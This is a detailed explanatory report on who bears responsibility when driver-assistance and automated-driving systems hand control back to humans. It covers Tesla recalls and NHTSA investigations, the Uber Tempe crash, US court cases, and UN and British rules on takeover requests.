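An American carmaker that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and offer a free remedy. Tesla did so on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with the agency. It stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that in certain circumstances the controls on automatic steering "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, almost every Tesla with the feature then on American roads.

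Tesla wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation, although it entered 100% as the estimated share of cars with the defect. It also repeated that the driver is the operator of the vehicle whenever automatic steering is on. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least thirteen fatal crashes.

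The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that the steering is off | An optional setting that makes a steering override cancel cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic lights and similar controls |
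| Drivers stop attending as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers lose attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the cabin camera |
| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

Four of these changes are meant to ensure that the driver is already watching the road, and the optional setting makes an accidental override easier to notice. None of the changes warns the driver earlier about a stopped fire engine. The recall therefore treated inattention as the defect and did not give drivers more time to take over.

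On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another, RQ24009, into whether the remedy was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency already knew of twenty crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads and five followed accidental overrides. None caused an injury. All three kinds of crash therefore continued after the update, but whether they became rarer is unclear without mileage figures.

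In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the attention warnings began. The setting meant to prevent unnoticed overrides was off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu, and drivers could switch it off again, even while driving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had issued updates outside the recall for problems that included skidding on wet roads.

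By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the update works, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the remedy.

### Does Autopilot switch off to escape blame?

The finding that Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact led to a popular theory that Tesla designed it to do this so that the company could say the system was off when the car crashed. Futurism argued more cautiously that the finding casts doubt on crash reports that supposedly clear Autopilot.

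That narrower point is sound. If a system steers a car towards a fire engine for eight seconds and then stops steering half a second before the crash, it is true but badly misleading to say that "Autopilot was off at impact".

The published documents do not support the claim about motive. NHTSA reported the timing without giving a reason for it. One innocent explanation is that the software detected the danger too late to handle it. That would fit the collision warnings and emergency braking that came at about the same moment, but NHTSA did not confirm this either. Only Tesla's design records could show how its engineers chose the conditions under which the software gives up control.

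A crash stayed in the regulator's inquiry even if Autopilot switched off in the last second. For the engineering analysis, NHTSA (2022) told Tesla to count any crash in which the system had been on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, and the agency treated all sixteen emergency-scene and roadworks crashes as Autopilot crashes. Autopilot also did not always switch off before impact. In the Culver City crash, it was still on when the car hit the fire engine.

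Tesla has also reported its own systems as engaged in fatal crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) describes one in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. "Engaged" in such a report does not necessarily mean that the system was steering at the moment of impact, but Tesla's report is hard to reconcile with a policy of hiding the system's involvement.

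Better evidence supports a complaint about missing information. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's cars had not automatically reported to the company. Lambert noted that parts of the Route 55 report were redacted. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same concern about federal records of three further crashes. These gaps make it harder for outsiders to judge a crash, whether or not anyone intended the last-second disengagement to mislead.

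### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. If his account is correct, the car was driving itself without a conscious supervisor when it hit the house.

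The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) cite data from the car showing that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, but security footage showed the car going straight on. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

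The findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash, according to *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026). A Tesla executive said publicly in June that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down. The Next Web reported that investigators found searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" on the driver's phone. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy, a local news site, and the victim's family has sued him and Tesla.

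The data show that the driver pressed the pedal, but not his state of mind. The NTSB has not said how long before impact he pressed it or whether he was conscious. It has not yet determined the probable cause, and its final report should take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. NHTSA is investigating separately.

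Even so, Katy is very different from the emergency-scene crashes, in which the cars approached a hazard under automation and the drivers failed to act. In Katy, the driver's input took the car to more than twice the speed limit, so a longer warning might have made no difference. A driver's statement that the automation was on can be as misleading as a manufacturer's denial.

### Where the Full Self-Driving inquiries stand

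FSD can steer, control speed, change lanes and respond to traffic signals, but the driver must still supervise it. In its most advanced investigation of the system, NHTSA is examining whether drivers get enough warning. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. It now covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says this stage typically precedes a recall, and counts three concurrent investigations of FSD at the time.

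FSD relies on cameras alone, so sun glare, dust or fog can impair its view of the road. Tesla added software meant to detect this and alert the driver. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation will test whether it does so "with sufficient time to respond". In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

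NHTSA had identified nine crashes by March, one of them fatal, and was examining six more incidents. Tesla began work on an improved version of the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also suspected that limitations in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting.

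These crashes may have left drivers less time than the Autopilot crashes did. A fire engine on a clear motorway is visible for many seconds even if the car fails to recognise it, but fog or glare that blinds a camera can also hide the vehicle ahead from the driver. NHTSA has not published visibility times for the nine crashes. If those times are short, it will be harder to argue that an attentive driver would have reacted in time without a warning. Tesla could reply that drivers can see fog or glare themselves and should slow down or take over before any obstacle appears.

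In October 2025, NHTSA opened another inquiry, this one into traffic violations by cars with FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver supervising FSD while approaching a red light has to judge whether the car will brake, and by the time it clearly won't, there may be too little road left to stop.

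NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome in either inquiry. Shepardson reports that since 2016 the agency has also opened nearly 50 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, and that about two dozen people died in those crashes.

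## How have courts divided blame when a supervised system failed?

In cases that ended in a plea or a verdict, drivers have taken most of the blame, and prosecutors have charged only drivers. One jury has held Tesla liable for a fatal Autopilot crash, but it assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. Courts have rarely had to decide whether the person supervising had time to act.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

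On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system designed to drive a set route by itself. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and cameras.

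| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the car or Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, outside the car's path | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around it |
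| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | A one-second delay before braking began |
| About 1 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounded and the car planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had failed to predict Herzberg's path because it discarded the record of her movements whenever it reclassified her. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

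Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If gentler braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, but it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

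Uber also limited how quickly the car's deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car had begun braking under that limit 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have slowed by less than 10 mph.

The alert gave Vasquez 0.2 seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to react. She had already looked up by then, and she steered about a second after looking back at the road. That is faster than the two to three seconds typical of urgent takeovers in experiments.

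The NTSB nevertheless concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. Herzberg appears on the video only about two seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much farther than the camera had. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate, a driver who saw Herzberg four seconds before the collision could have taken almost three seconds to react and still stopped in time. A driver who saw her only two seconds before it would have had to react in less than one second.

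The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg even if Vasquez had not reacted. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the simulations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that automatic braking could have prevented her death after it was too late for most drivers to do so.

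### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show during the drive. Police determined that she was watching *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was checking work messages. The NTSB found that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times.

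In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one, and it rarely reviewed the in-car video it could have used to check on them. The board called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have planned for it.

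Criminal responsibility, by contrast, fell on Vasquez alone. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her case is often cited as an example of a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

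Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether Uber's one-second delay or the disabled emergency braking should have reduced her responsibility. Her lawyers would have had a strong argument that she lacked time to intervene in the final 1.2 seconds, but prosecutors could have answered that she had looked down almost five seconds before that.

### A prosecution over Autopilot

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in the Civic. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The case was thought to be the first US felony prosecution of a driver using a widely available driver-assistance system.

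A Tesla engineer testified at a preliminary hearing that the car had registered a hand on the steering wheel. The data also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. In 2023, a judge sentenced him to two years' probation and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

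This case did not involve a late handover, because Autopilot did not stop for traffic lights at the time and there was no reason for it to prompt the driver to take over. He had to notice the light himself. Like most of the drivers in NHTSA's emergency-scene crashes, he apparently satisfied the car's check for hands on the wheel, but that check did not measure what the law required of him.

### Benavides v. Tesla

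On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Model S through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the undisputed facts. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, and then pressed the accelerator to go faster. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes.

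Even if McGee had braked at 7 metres per second squared when Autopilot aborted, 1.65 seconds before the collision, the car would still have hit the Tahoe at about 25 mph. But he accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had been watching. At 62 mph, the car took 11 seconds to cover that distance, and he could have waited about nine seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

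McGee's record made his position worse. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He frequently pulled over to cancel a strikeout by putting the car in park and then back into drive. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. He knew that the car would not stop for stop signs, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

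The plaintiffs built their case on Tesla's design, which they argued had encouraged McGee to stop watching the road long before the late abort. The owner's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane country road with a stop sign. They also argued that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly and that the car should have warned McGee or braked. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought the software from Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because it would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

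The claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers was based partly on its marketing. In a company video, Tesla had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. McGee said that Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase, and there was no evidence that he had seen the video.

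Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows that drivers must watch the road. Judge Beth Bloom instead asked whether an ordinary consumer would find it obvious that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous. Since that test concerns ordinary consumers, Tesla's public claims could count even if McGee had never heard them.

Tesla also argued, with good evidence, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. The parties agreed that McGee had been better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

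Bloom still sent the case to a jury. Under Florida law, a defect must be a substantial factor in an injury, but it need not be the only or main cause. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent. Fortune reported that she dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but allowed those about design and warnings to proceed.

This ruling may help other plaintiffs more than the verdict does, because Bloom explained why a driver's admitted inattention does not by itself defeat a claim against the manufacturer. Jurors do not publish their reasoning. Other courts are free to disagree with her.

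### How the jury reached $243 million

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The plaintiffs had already settled with McGee, so he was not a defendant, but the jury still had to assess his share. The figures come from Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Angulo's full loss is calculated from his share of the award.

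| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | $242.6 million |

Tesla does not owe the other 67% of the compensatory damages, about $86 million, because defendants in Florida generally pay only their own share. The plaintiffs' settlement with McGee is confidential, so it is unknown how much of that amount they recovered.

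Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so the jury did not reduce them by McGee's share of the blame. The punitive award makes up more than four-fifths of what Tesla has to pay. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how the jury divided blame for the crash, and Tesla did fairly well in that division. A commentator in Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* thought that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver had worked "to some extent", but saw the size of the punitive award as a warning to the company.

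### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that McGee alone caused the injuries and that no missing warning contributed to them. It also objected to the jury hearing about Musk's statements, other accidents and a dispute over the car's crash data. Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

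Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla in the case, listed the appeal as pending in August. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other trade groups argue against liability. They say that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge of its time. In their view, the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more. They warn that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. They also point out that a car made to brake for obstacles outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might then hit it.

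The point about unnecessary braking is fair, and Uber's engineers had the same worry. But the Chamber overstates its case when it says McGee "overrode every safety feature". The parties agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as the car approached the junction, but disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking.

Better designs also existed in 2019, although few cars had them. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017. It worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. How much this helps the plaintiffs depends on which of Florida's two tests for a design defect applies. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and consumers might not have expected features that were so rare. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced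 the danger, and a single working example is valuable evidence of that. Under either test, the plaintiffs must still show that the design contributed to the crash, and McGee might have dropped his phone while driving without automation.

Tesla has a stronger case on punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, explains in its brief supporting Tesla. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, citing evidence that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Federal judges applying Florida law normally follow such a decision unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

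The plaintiffs can reply that their evidence went beyond industry standards. Tesla had recorded McGee's repeated misuse but had not significantly restricted his access to Autopilot. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, told Insurance Journal that Tesla put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe".

Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Tesla argues that Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages awarded against it, or about $128 million. If the cap were instead three times the full $129 million loss, it would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to its share of the compensatory damages, or $42.6 million.

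### Why an injured bystander does better than an injured driver

Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so the jury had no reason to reduce their damages for fault, as it would have had if an inattentive driver had sued. The table applies the same 67/33 split to a loss of $10 million.

| Who is injured | What the manufacturer owes |
|---|---|
| A bystander or passenger, where each defendant pays only its share | $3.3 million |
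| A bystander or passenger, where any defendant can be made to pay the whole loss | Up to $10 million |
| The driver, where fault only reduces the award | $3.3 million |
| The driver, where being mostly at fault bars the claim | Nothing |

The last rule applies in most American states, according to a Marquette University Law School commentary on the verdict. In those states, McGee would have recovered nothing if he had been the one injured, even if the jury thought Autopilot was defective. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

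Tesla won earlier trials in California because jurors did not accept that its car was to blame. The rule above does not explain those wins, because in California a driver's fault reduces an award but does not bar it. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street while Autopilot was on. Jurors told reporters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

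The second trial, in Riverside County later that year, was the first over a death. In 2019, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a motorway at about 65 mph and hit a tree, killing Lee and badly injuring his two passengers. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jurors cleared the company by nine votes to three on their fourth day of deliberations, although Marquette University Law School says they "had no trouble" doing so. The passengers lost too, although nobody blamed them for the crash. Because they were not at fault, they would not have faced a deduction from any damages, but they still had to prove that the product was defective.

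Tesla has settled many of the other cases before a jury could decide them. One involved a driver who hit a concrete barrier while playing a game on his phone. In June 2026, the company settled a case about a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In September, it settled the case over the 2023 collision with a fire engine in California that killed Genesis Mendoza Martinez and seriously injured his brother Caleb, a passenger.

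The judge in the Mendoza case ruled in 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that a fraudulent misrepresentation claim could go ahead. 凤凰网 reported that this ruling pushed Tesla to settle. It may well have, but Tesla could have had other reasons, including the size of the Florida verdict.

Settlements make it hard to generalise from the trials. Both sides tend to settle when they fear a jury, so the few cases that reach a verdict may not be typical. A confidential settlement also leaves no finding about who was at fault.

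### Cases in which time really was short

Of these trials, Lee's came closest to addressing whether a person had time to act. The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the motorway, and they showed the jury a 2017 internal Tesla analysis of incorrect steering commands. Tesla replied that the analysis dealt with a theoretical problem and did not identify a defect. If the plaintiffs were right, even a sober and attentive driver might not have had time to correct the steering. The jury found no manufacturing defect, so it never had to decide whether Lee could have reacted in time.

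In the Florida case, McGee's distraction made the late abort legally unimportant. A court would have to take the lack of time more seriously if the car had swerved while the driver was watching the road, or if the driver had unknowingly switched off the steering. The manufacturer could not then blame several seconds of inattention, and would have to argue that the driver should not have used the system on that road or that an alert driver would have corrected the error in time.

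*Ferguson v. Bombardier* (2007), an aviation case about causation, may be relevant here. The Eleventh Circuit considered the 2001 crash of a military transport plane in Georgia, which killed 21 people. Legal writers usually cite it as a case in which a claim over a faulty autopilot failed because the plane had been badly loaded and would have crashed anyway. On that reading, a defect that made no difference to the outcome does not create liability. A driver accused of negligence could similarly argue that their inattention made no difference.

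## What does the law say when a car may drive itself and then asks for help?

A driver who was looking away when a Level 3 car asked for help has a much better defence than a Level 2 driver, because the Level 3 driver was allowed to look away. The scope of this defence varies by country. Once Britain's new Act is fully in force, a driver there will be immune from prosecution for the car's driving until the time for taking over has run out. In Germany, the defence depends on whether the driver responded without undue delay. China is still drafting its rules, and the rules in American states differ.

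Wherever the crash happens, a dispute about a Level 3 car mainly concerns the seconds after the takeover request and whether the car should have given the driver more time to respond.

### What the car must do before it lets go

UN Regulation No. 157 contains the most detailed rules on this handover. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). China and the United States are not parties to the underlying agreement. The regulation originally allowed these systems to drive at up to 60 km/h, and the current version allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

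The required timing of a takeover request depends on the reason for it.

| Reason for the request | When it must come |
|---|---|
| An event known in advance, such as the motorway exit | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds |
| An event not known in advance, such as roadworks or a fallen load | As soon as the car detects it |
| A failure that stops the system from meeting the rules | Immediately on detection |
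| The driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt | Immediately |
| The driver seems unavailable, for example asleep | After a warning of no more than 15 seconds |

After the request, the car must keep driving. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver was reading email on the car's screen, the car must remove the email at once. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include a vibration or similar physical warning.

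If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops on the hard shoulder or in its own lane, depending on the road and the car's abilities.

By these figures, a car that holds 130 km/h for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared covers about 520 metres and takes 19 seconds to stop. It must therefore ask the driver to take over at least 520 metres before a known event, unless it slows down in the meantime.

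The regulation sets no minimum warning for an unexpected event. The 10 seconds only limit how soon the car may stop waiting for the driver. A car that detects a fallen load five seconds before reaching it complies with the timing rule if it immediately asks the driver to take over. In that case, the car's duty to keep driving and respond to the load on its own protects the driver.

When a collision is imminent, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. It brakes as hard as necessary, up to full capacity, and may also swerve. It may delay handing control back until the danger has passed, so that a startled driver who grabs the wheel does not cancel the braking.

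The regulation sets a precise standard for another vehicle cutting in. If that vehicle keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Drivers can rarely take over that quickly, so only the machine can meet this standard.

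The main exception is a severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit. The United Nations text allows for the possibility that the car cannot then meet the other requirements. The car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and need only "aim at enabling a safe transition of control". It could therefore comply with the regulation and still give the driver almost no warning.

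The rules also govern how the automated system turns off. The car must guard against accidental deactivation, and it must check that the driver is attentive before treating hands on the wheel as a response to a takeover request. Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or holding its speed. This helps prevent the mode confusion that NHTSA found in Autopilot crashes.

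Regulation 157 may not govern every future Level 3 car, because a 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### Four seconds of warning, five seconds needed

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway where its system may operate. A van has broken down ahead, and a mechanic is standing beside it. The driver is reading email on the car's screen, as the rules permit. The car asks for help four seconds before it would reach the van, but the driver needs five seconds to steer or brake. The car hits the van without slowing down and injures the mechanic.

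Under Regulation 157, this crash should not happen in a working car, because the regulation requires the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system may operate. A car travelling at 30 metres per second must brake at 3.75 metres per second squared to stop within the distance it would cover in four seconds. At 130 km/h, it must brake at 4.5, which is still below the threshold of 5 at which the regulation treats a collision as imminent. Unless something else intervened, the car either suffered a severe failure or did not perform as its approval required.

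This matters for liability because the driver's lack of one more second looks like the cause of the crash only if one ignores what the car should have done during the first four seconds. The answers under different laws follow.

| Where | Who pays the mechanic | Who may face prosecution | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once its scheme is running | The car's insurer, which may then claim against the maker | Not the driver, if the time for taking over is still running | How many seconds are enough |
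| Germany | The car's keeper, through compulsory insurance | The driver, if careless | How many seconds are enough |
| China, under current law | The car's insurers, and the maker if a defect caused the crash | Uncertain for a Level 3 driver | How blame divides after a late request |
| United States | Whoever the mechanic can prove was at fault, or the maker of a defective car | The driver, with defences that vary by state | Who answers for a "system" that counts as the operator |

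### Britain: immunity until the time runs out

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driving seat the user-in-charge while an approved system is driving. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light.

The immunity covers only the driving. A user-in-charge can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed, leaving the car parked illegally, or using a toll road without paying. They also lose the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that the system works where it should not.

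The immunity can end after a transition demand, as British law also calls a takeover request. Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the minister must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- any lawful user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities;
- the transition period is long enough for the user to prepare to take control and then take it;
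- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally during that period;
- the car gives a further alert when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with a user who has not taken over by then.

The Act does not specify how long the transition period must be. If the approved period were 10 seconds, the driver in the example would have had six seconds left at impact and would be immune, even though another driver might have reacted in three.

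If the approved period were only three seconds, the crash would come one second after it ended, when the user's immunity normally no longer applies. But section 48 restores the immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who did not take over. Hitting a stationary van one second after the period ended would be good evidence of such a failure.

The burden of proof differs between these two situations. A defendant who relies on the basic immunity must prove that the system was driving and that the transition period had not ended. A defendant who blames the car's response after the period ended need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Drivers who rely on the immunity will depend heavily on the car's records.

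Suppose instead that the driver grabs the wheel after 3.5 seconds and still hits the van. The driver is no longer the user-in-charge, but section 47 also protects them from the consequences of what the car did earlier. They lose that protection only if the offence also results from their own driving after taking over, and that driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances", which presumably include having had control for half a second.

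As sections 47 and 48 of the Act are worded, a user-in-charge who sees the van before any demand and does nothing keeps the immunity. This is hard to accept if the user could have saved a life by braking, but it gives drivers a clear rule and avoids an argument in every trial about what someone reading email should have noticed.

A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal, but it is not automatically guilty of the offence a driver would have committed. The government can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation after a traffic infraction, and the Act provides for financial penalties. The Act also creates separate offences for withholding safety information or giving false information. If the company has been honest with the regulator, there may be nobody to prosecute for the mechanic's injuries.

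Compensation falls under a different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The mechanic does not have to prove that the driver was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes the 2024 Act as building on this role for insurers.

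The insurer must also compensate the driver in the example, because the 2018 Act covers the insured person as well as third parties. It may reduce the payment for contributory negligence. It owes the driver nothing if the accident happened wholly because the driver negligently let the car start driving itself when that was inappropriate. This exception does not apply to someone who reads email in a car that is operating where it should.

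None of this yet helps an ordinary British motorist. The user-in-charge sections of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* did not come into force when it passed, and the official text still marks parts of the Act as prospective. The minister also cannot authorise any car until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

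The insurance rule is in force, but it applies only to cars that the government has listed as able to drive themselves. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, last updated in May 2026, sets out the listing arrangements. The government does not appear to have listed any Level 3 car on sale to the public, so for now a British driver who reads email behind the wheel counts as a distracted driver.

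### Germany: the keeper pays, and the driver must answer promptly

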